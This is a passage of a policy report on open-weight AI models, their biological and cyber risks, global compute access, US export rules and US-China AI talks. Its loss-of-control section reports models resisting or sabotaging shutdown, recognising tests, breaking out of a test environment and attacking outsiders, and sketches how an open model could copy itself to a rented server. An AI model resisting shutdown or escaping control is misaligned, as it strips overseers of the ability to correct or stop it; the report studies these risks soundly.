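Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so the evidence comes from tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses. The researchers trained one version on biology tasks relevant to creating a threat and let it search the web. They trained another to solve hacking challenges. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. The biology version was slightly more capable than other open models of the time.

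This comes close to measuring marginal risk, because the researchers compared the altered model with what already existed. But it provides little evidence about today's open models. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scored about 141, and Kimi K2.6, released eight months later, scored about 152. That difference of about 11 points is larger than the 8-point gap between open and closed models. Nobody has published a comparable worst-case test for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

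Filtering the training data offers some protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models from scratch and filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse at unrelated tasks.

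However, a filtered model could use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many, and nobody knows whether filtering works as well at that size. A larger model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

The risk from current open models is therefore unproven, but not necessarily low. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' biological ability to reach a harmful level "soon". A 2025 model from OpenAI added little danger, and anyone making a weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill. But a biological attack could do far more harm than most cyberattacks, and a six-month lead is much less useful when defenders have to develop a vaccine.

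The most informative evidence would come from a controlled laboratory trial using harmless organisms. If beginners with a fine-tuned open model did clearly better than beginners with the internet and older open models, the case for withholding similar models would be strong. If they did no better, or if filtering still worked in large models with search tools, the case would be much weaker.

### Loss of human control

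The fear is that an AI agent will resist its operators or keep working after they try to stop it. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety company, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for this in autumn 2026. The model resisted some attempts to shut it down but had only a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its developers, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). The version released in August was substantially safer than the one from April.

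Concordia warned, however, that the improvement depends on safeguards that a skilled user can bypass. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but promised not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. That is better than DeepSeek testing its own model, but less independent than a test it had no part in.

Fangcun AI ran such a test in October on a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. It had the model solve maths problems on a simulated computer and warned it that the next problem would trigger a shutdown program. The model disabled the program in 39% of trials. That rate fell to 2.56% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. The researchers cautioned that the result doesn't show a conscious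 wish to survive. A model trained to finish its work may treat the shutdown as an obstacle.

Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's public service, so the 39% figure applies to the hosted version. Someone with the weights could train the model to obey better or worse. The model also often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, according to The Straits Times, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the same ability in leading Chinese and Western models in November. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use.

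Openness could make an escape harder to reverse. A closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere, whereas an open model's weights are already online, so an agent would only need to download them and pay for a server. Nobody could then switch off every copy. A very large model would need several data-centre chips, which would be expensive and fairly hard to hide, but a small model might not need them.

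The added danger from open release is so far mostly a worry about future models. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI but did not try to attack other companies' websites, while closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did attack outsiders. This suggests that a model's ability and its operators' care have mattered more than who holds the weights. It doesn't show that openness is safer, because the closed models were more capable.

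That would change if an open model could reliably obtain a server, copy itself there and keep running without human help. The worry would ease if open models did not resist shutdown even after testers had removed their safeguards, in tests the models could not distinguish from real use.

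## Whether open release makes countries more equal

A hospital in Nairobi that downloads Kimi gets the same file as a hospital in Shanghai or Boston. China relies on this fact when it presents open release as a way to spread AI to poorer countries. But China's equal-rights claim covers developing AI as well as using it, and a downloaded model helps much more with use than with development.

### Using, adapting and building

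A country uses AI when its people run a finished model, for example to translate court documents. It adapts AI when its engineers fine-tune a model on their own data, perhaps to teach it a language the developer neglected. To build a frontier model, it has to train one from scratch until it is nearly as capable as the best in the world.

The table gives rough requirements for each, assuming Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The power figures exclude cooling, and the staff row is based on judgement.

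| | Use a model with a trillion weights | Adapt a model with 14 billion weights | Build a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | At least 13 | 3, or 1 with a cheaper method | About 32,000 for 90 days |
| Power | About 20 kilowatts | Under 10 kilowatts | About 40 megawatts |
| Data | The user's own documents | Thousands to millions of examples | Trillions of tokens |
| Staff | A few engineers | Engineers, and people who know the language or subject | Hundreds of specialists |

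The figure for building a model is based on 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in both the abandoned American rule of 2025 and China's draft export list. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so about 32,000 of them would take 90 days to train the model. That covers one successful training run, and developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments that fail.

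Adapting a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, but it takes more memory per weight than running one. The computer has to record recent adjustments to every weight, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 14 billion weights therefore needs 224 GB, or three chips, and one with a trillion weights would need 200 chips. Engineers can avoid most of this extra memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on.

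### Running a trillion weights

At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB, so holding it requires at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Thirteen chips would leave only 40 GB for the conversations in progress, which is too little for a busy service. Since servers usually hold eight chips, a buyer would probably get two servers, with 16 chips and 1,280 GB in total.

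Compressing each weight to half a byte halves the file to 500 GB, which fits on seven chips, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Even when heavily compressed, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs 18 chips.

At $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 16 chips costs about $350,000 a year. A finance ministry or a large bank could pay that, and a health ministry could share the machines among hundreds of clinics, but a single clinic could not afford them. An organization that bought the servers instead would need 20 kilowatts of steady power, plus cooling and, where the grid is unreliable, a generator.

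A smaller model with 14 billion weights takes up 14 GB at one byte per weight and runs on a good laptop. For most poor countries, open models of about this size matter more than the largest ones.

### Where the computing power is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), compiles public information on 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the sample, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. They estimated that the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and it omits machines whose owners don't disclose them. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the American lead is too large to be explained by these gaps in the data.

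*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) checked where nine large cloud companies offered AI chips to the public and found them in only about thirty countries. The count misses private and government machines, but a start-up in a country with no AI chips offered to the public has to rent them abroad.

A country that hosts data centres doesn't necessarily get to use their chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast of January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Despite this capacity, a Malaysian university might still struggle to rent a few dozen chips.

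India has a large software industry and many engineers, but it too is far from the frontier. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* cites estimates that leading laboratories have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, in some cases over a million. The newspaper's experts thought India would need to spend tens of billions of dollars to narrow the gap, and downloading Kimi does not reduce that amount.

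### Chinese models in developing countries

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It based the estimate on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for population, internet access and device ownership. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and it probably can't tell much from this data about the use of copies on private servers. The figure is therefore mostly evidence that a free chatbot from a Chinese company is popular in Africa, and DeepSeek could shut that chatbot off at any time.

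The adaptation of open models is better evidence for China's case. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, to understand Uganda's languages. In Sunbird's own tests in 2025, the fine-tuned models beat the leading models in most of those languages. No large American or Chinese company was likely to do this work, because the market is too small. Sunbird could do it because Alibaba had already paid for the expensive initial training.

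AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, also moved to Qwen in 2025 for a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages. It had built earlier versions on Meta's and Google's open models. Although Singapore is rich, many speakers of those languages are not.

These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have a reliable count of such projects by country. They show that a small team with open weights can move from using a model to adapting it. Building a foundation model from scratch is rarer. Sarvam AI is one of the first Indian start-ups to have done so, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026).

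China has mostly offered to help other countries use AI. In its AI+ initiative of 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed to help countries "understand, accept and apply AI". The text doesn't mention chips, computing power or open models. The ministry's Action Plan from two months earlier did call for shared infrastructure, but Beijing's most concrete promises are about applying AI.

### The June 2026 suspension

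On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept working.

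*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) describes what it calls the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days.

US officials were worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to make the model do hacking work it was supposed to refuse. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* mentions reports that a Chinese group had found the method. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had turned up only a few minor security flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass.

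The Commerce Department eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Users had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks when Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In the same period OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved.

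The suspension particularly alarmed India, which accounts for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, more than any country except the United States. A few Indian companies and agencies had received early access to Mythos that month to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Neehar Pathare, who runs the security company 63SATS Cybertech, told Financial Express that the withdrawal created a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". As Beijing would have hoped, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted the Indian government to make sure that organisations adopted smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese.

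Relying on open models was reasonable for ordinary work. An open model on a server in Chennai would have kept running through June, and no official in Washington could have stopped it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice, and the same risk applies to their foreign customers.

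But an open model would not have replaced Mythos, because even the best one was still months behind it at hacking. Downloading a model protects a country from losing access to that model, but in June India lost access to a newer one.

Washington can also cite the suspension as an argument for closed models, since nobody could have withdrawn published weights. But if even Anthropic didn't get the details, the Indian agencies that lost access could not have judged whether the danger justified the order.

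### The November 2026 chip rule

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on AI chips in data centres outside the United States, and it took effect three days later. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that those companies could still rent them in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia. The Bureau wanted to stop these rentals.

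One of the rule's two main parts requires exporters to get a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or some twenty other countries. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This part also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

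A Chinese company with 750 H100s could comfortably run a trillion-weight model, but training would be slow. In a year of continuous use, the chips would perform just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half as many as the largest Chinese training runs have used. The threshold therefore restricts training models much more than running them.

The other part requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, for any customer and any use. The Bureau says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to buyers such as Chinese companies. Exports to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

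Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. As a result, an American cloud company can expand in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor, or a Brazilian university with no Chinese customers, has to wait for permission. The Bureau will consider, among other things, how far Brazil's authorities cooperate with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

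The effect of the US chip rule may still be modest. Exame's *EUA incluem Brasil em regra para chips de IA; entenda* (2026) says that Brazil faces an extra step, not a ban, and The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many shipments the rule will affect. But in Malaysia, shares in two companies tied to data-centre construction fell by nearly 20% in a day, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

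A US limit on selling chips to Chinese companies achieves little if they can rent the same chips in Johor, and the customer's true owner may be hard to identify. The part of the rule about data centres addresses this problem directly, but the five-country part is cruder. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, a condition on that project would have been enough.

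The list of restricted customers is crude too. It follows American arms embargoes, so it includes Haiti, Eritrea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Few companies in Haiti want 750 H100s, but Chinese diplomats can easily cite Haiti's inclusion when they argue for equal rights to AI.

The rule's legality is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to say its rules didn't cover renting out computing power. It also notes that the Bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress has not passed.

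The rule increases demand for downloadable models because somebody else has already paid for the computing needed to train them. If a Brazilian laboratory cannot count on getting thousands of chips, building on Qwen looks much better than training a model from scratch. American export rules are now tighter on the machines that run models but looser on the models themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau used the same document to formally remove the 2025 control on exporting closed model weights, which it had never enforced.

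But a downloaded model needs those machines too, so the rule makes open weights harder for some buyers to run even as it makes them more attractive. It could also reduce the supply of open models, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent computing abroad may train fewer models to give away.

### Depending on China instead

If Indian organisations followed Vembu's advice, they would no longer be subject to US government decisions but would depend partly on China's. Alibaba already keeps its largest new model closed, and under the draft export list Beijing could stop a future release. Copies of Qwen already downloaded would keep working, but newer software might stop supporting them, and programmers used to Alibaba's formats would be reluctant to switch to another model.

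This dependence is milder than the one India discovered in June. Users of open weights who lose a supplier have time to find another, and AI Singapore's experience suggests that changing the base model is manageable. Much of what Sunbird needs to repeat its work, above all its collection of Ugandan text, stays in Kampala whatever Alibaba does. A country that keeps its own training data and tests can use them with a model from Amazon, Mistral or anyone else, while a country that only downloads finished models would not have them.

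Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, warned after the suspension against confusing "access with ownership". He was referring to American hosted models. The warning also applies to Chinese open models, but less strongly, because the user at least owns the copy.

### Countries with weak defences

An open model makes attacks easier for criminals everywhere, but it makes defence easier only for organisations with staff to do that work. A bank in London has a security team that can use the model to find the bank's weaknesses before attackers do. A provincial hospital in a poor country may have only one technician, who also has other duties.

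Poorer countries could therefore lose more from a dangerous release than rich ones, even though the model is equally available to all of them. This is a serious objection to the idea that open release makes countries more equal, and the Chinese texts on equal rights contain no answer to it.

Keeping models closed doesn't protect those countries very well either. Few of their hospitals get early access to a model like Mythos, and the Indian agencies that did get access lost it within weeks. If a new model is only slightly better at hacking than existing open ones, a poor country would probably lose more from not having it for translation, teaching and software than it would gain from the attacks prevented. If the new model were far better at hacking, preventing attacks would probably matter more.

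Countries such as India, Brazil and Malaysia, which have engineers and some chips but no frontier laboratory, are likely to gain the most from open release. The poorest countries can use small models cheaply, but most can't yet adapt them much, and they have the fewest people to deal with attacks.

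## The talks from 2023 to 2025

American officials usually present their proposed limits on AI as safety measures. Chinese officials tend to suspect that the limits are meant to hold China back, and US chip controls give them some reason to. The two governments still tried to discuss AI risks between November 2023 and the end of 2025. They held one formal meeting, in May 2024, and their presidents later agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risks then lapsed.

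### Bletchley and Woodside

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. At the opening session, Wu repeated two of the main demands in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published two weeks earlier. He said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI, and he called for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms.

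The same day, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They also agreed to work together to identify shared risks, while each government made its own policies in response. The declaration did not conflict with Wu's speech, because it did not limit what anyone could build or publish.

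An American official later said that the United States and China had both helped negotiate the summit's outcomes, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). But on the second day, China did not join the smaller group of governments and companies that backed government testing of new models. China's signature shows that Beijing was willing to acknowledge extreme risks in public, but it is little evidence of what Beijing would do to reduce them.

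President Biden and President Xi met two weeks later, on 15 November, in Woodside, California. They agreed that experts from both governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. It was one of three main agreements that day, alongside renewed military contacts and cooperation against fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

Unofficial talks seem to have prepared the way for the summit's results on AI. In "Track 2" dialogues, academics and former officials test ideas that their governments can disown. Brookings and Tsinghua University had been running one on AI and national security since about 2019. A participant in one such dialogue told DefenseScoop (2024) that without these talks AI probably would not have been among the summit's results, because officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject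 before recommending it to their leaders. The explanation is plausible, though participants have an obvious reason to credit their own work.

### Geneva, May 2024

On 10 May 2024, before the experts met, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and were not seeking a joint statement. They ruled out joint research and said American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Those policies include the chip controls, which the US government had revised several times in the previous 18 months.

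On 14 May, about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). The table draws on the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and on the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting technology envoy | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
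| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, economic planning commission, internet regulator, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Main themes | AI safety and risk management; the benefits of safe AI for all countries | AI risks; AI for economic and social development; global rules made mainly through the UN |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

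Watson did not say what misuse she meant, according to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The Chinese ministry called the exchange professional and constructive, and said both sides recognised AI's opportunities and risks. Neither government announced new commitments.

Both sides also stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer, according to The Japan Times. This was the only subject on which the two presidents later agreed.

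### How the conversation turned to chips

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper in 2026 that they did this because Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

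Sullivan did not lead the delegation, and the account may be partly shaped by hindsight. The newspaper reports that the Americans arrived with "high hopes", but their officials had told reporters four days earlier to expect very little.

No Chinese delegate seems to have given a comparable public account. The Chinese ministry's statement confirms that its officials complained about American restrictions, but not that the complaint dominated the meeting. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), from China-US Focus, reports without naming a source that the Chinese side tried to get the limits on technology transfers reversed and proposed joint research. If that is right, China asked for two things that Washington had publicly refused before the meeting.

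China still had a fair reason to raise the controls. They were the American AI policy that affected it most, so a meeting that excluded them would have covered mainly American concerns. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls, also attended. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cites observers who said Washington hindered cooperation by treating AI as a field of competition.

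Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024. Under such a deal, Washington would relax its chip export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. American officials had good reason to be wary, because they had no reliable way to check whether a Chinese laboratory had kept a promise about safety.

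### Mismatched delegations and doubts about the risks

Some American experts put more of the blame on who attended the talks. Singer says the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a similar argument.

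The official lists only partly support this. Yang managed relations with a region, while Chhabra and Center both worked on technology. But China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. The lists don't show how much these officials knew about AI safety or how much they spoke.

Better preparation might have helped. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. That criticism applies to Washington as well as Beijing. Preparation would not have made the chip controls negotiable, but the two sides could have agreed beforehand how much time to spend on them.

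Chinese officials may also have thought the extreme risks too remote to deserve much attention. Sullivan said they were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence was coming soon and would change everything. Losing control of an AI system therefore seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI. Singer agrees that only one side took the most extreme risks seriously at the time.

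But China had signed a warning about catastrophic harm from AI at Bletchley six months before the Geneva talks. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its dangers as it claimed. His evidence is mostly what Chinese technologists said in 2026, so it does not show what officials believed in 2024. Officials could have believed in the risks and still thought that chips mattered more.

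### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry published almost the same sentence. The two countries had not made this statement together before.

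The White House also reported that the presidents agreed on the need to address AI risks, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), leaves out all three points but includes international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

The two governments could agree on the sentence on nuclear weapons because it did not limit AI development in either country. Moonshot could still publish, and OpenAI could still train, the same models as before. Neither government had to change its chip policy, open a laboratory to inspectors or trust the other side's tests. The United States had already declared in 2022 that humans would stay involved in its decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither president had any reason to hand that decision to a machine.

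MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it.

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He thought the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in those fields. He called the principle a good place to start.

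A reporter pointed out that China had refused to join an earlier document from Seoul on AI and nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

The sentence covers less than some later descriptions suggest. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes it as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. But the wording would still allow an officer to use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response, if a president then made the decision. A false warning from the AI might still lead a human to order a launch. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on more detailed limits, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts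 are cautiously optimistic*.

Xi maintained China's wider complaint while making the agreement. At the same meeting he named China's right to development as one of four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge. He also criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small set of technologies. Biden defended the controls. The two presidents disagreed completely about chips but still reached an agreement that required no concession from either.

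The American election is also a weak explanation for the lack of progress in 2024. Beijing had some reason in May to wait for the result, but it agreed to the Lima statement eleven days after Donald Trump's victory, with an administration that had two months left. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Trump's team had promised to carry out the agreement.

### Paris and the lapse of 2025

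US-China relations were no calmer when Biden left office. In its last week, his administration published the rule on chips and closed model weights that the Trump administration later withdrew. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours.

The US position had shifted considerably by the next international summit, which France and India chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They called it the AI Action Summit, without "Safety" in the title. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement calling for AI that was open, inclusive, safe and accessible to poorer countries, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

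Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He warned that heavy regulation could protect established companies, and he advised governments not to depend on cheap technology from authoritarian states. He did not name China, but he was clearly referring to it.

At the Paris summit, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on AI security and to share the benefits of the technology. Chinese research institutions also presented a new association as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. At Bletchley, the United States had pressed for attention to extreme risks, while China had added demands for access. In Paris, China signed a text covering both safety and access, but the United States did not. The text was not binding, so signing it committed China to no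 more than signing at Bletchley had.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks after May 2024 until they agreed to revive the talks two years later, according to AI Safety in China. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. He is a political opponent of his successors, but Vance's speech supports his account.

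The two governments kept negotiating about chips. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The United States was willing to bargain over at least some chips, but it wanted magnets in return rather than safety commitments.

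The chip controls explain a good deal about the Geneva talks, where China wanted to discuss them and the Americans would not negotiate. But in 2025 the Americans did negotiate over the H20 chip, and no safety talks followed. This suggests that the controls were not the only obstacle to discussing safety. The change of administration better explains the absence of safety talks in 2025.

China still showed some interest. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Xi listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, according to the Chinese account. Neither side announced a meeting of experts.

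### Whether equal rights and open models blocked progress

China's two positions from Bletchley had different effects on the talks. At Geneva, Chinese delegates in effect repeated the demand for equal rights by objecting to American restrictions and calling for rule-making through the UN.

China's complaint about American chip controls is older than its claim of equal rights to AI. China took the controls to the World Trade Organization ten months before it published the Initiative, and it would almost certainly have raised them at Geneva without the equal-rights claim. The claim probably made compromise a little harder, because a government that presents its complaint as a matter of rights finds it awkward to settle for a small increase in chip supply.

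Neither government mentioned open-source models in its account of the Geneva talks, nor did Sullivan and Remler in what they later told the Los Angeles Times. Washington had not proposed limits on these models, so China's position on open release could hardly have blocked any. Two months after the talks, the NTIA advised against such limits for the time being.

A proposal to limit open weights would have been much harder to agree on than the nuclear statement, because it would have affected what Chinese companies could publish. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure on open models as a "backdoor way" to restrain China's competitiveness. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, supports cooperation on high-risk AI but warns against using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. She also says China would not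 accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, offers a practical way to reduce this suspicion. Xiao thinks the main obstacles to official talks are more political than technical, and she advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. That would not settle whether a given limit was fair, but it would avoid giving Chinese delegates a new grievance. The two governments had no chance to try this in 2025, when they held no formal talks on AI risks and Chinese companies overtook American ones as the leading publishers of open models.

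## The talks of 2026

During its first year, the Trump administration showed little interest in discussing AI risks with China. That changed in May 2026. By the end of November, Trump and Xi had met three times, and their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

### Why Washington changed its mind

The administration had mostly treated AI as a race with China until April, when Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because hackers could exploit it. A criminal group that obtained such a model could attack American banks and hospitals even if the United States won that race.

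Withholding Mythos could not solve the problem for long either. Open models were matching closed ones on hacking tasks within about four to seven months, so Washington could expect a comparable model to be available for download before the end of the year, most likely from a Chinese company.

The evidence that Mythos caused the change is mostly timing. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* cites the model as its example of AI's threat to cybersecurity, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent began talking about keeping models away from "non-state actors" roughly a month after Anthropic finished Mythos. But the May summit was largely about trade, and both governments wanted results they could announce.

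Relations were otherwise poor. Shortly before the summit, the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed in Beijing, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

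### Beijing, May

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, on the first visit by an American president in nine years. During the visit Bessent told CNBC that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He described its purpose differently, saying the two countries should work together so that AI served "the progress of human civilization" and the well-being of the international community. TAG24 does not quote him on keeping models away from anyone.

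Bessent's aim, taken literally, conflicts with open release because anyone, including criminals, can download an open model. He may have been thinking only of models like Mythos, whose weights criminals would have to steal. According to a report that neither government has confirmed, the summit's agenda included misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. If so, officials may have discussed the conflict directly.

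Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the new dialogue to cover more than the 2024 talks had, including AI's effect on youth employment. He thought leaving chip exports to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere". The two governments did keep chip controls out of the AI talks that followed. By American accounts, that subject had taken over the Geneva meeting.

Experts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Fudan University (2026) said the summit had brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, published by a Stanford University project, were less sure that the new channels would lead to much. The two governments formally established the dialogue only at the Washington summit four months later.

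### The right to choose a model

In August the two governments argued over which AI initiatives other countries should join. The US was reportedly planning to write to signatories of its "AI Opportunity Statement", warning them against joining initiatives whose requirements it considered incompatible with its own. China had launched its own AI organisation, WAICO, a month earlier.

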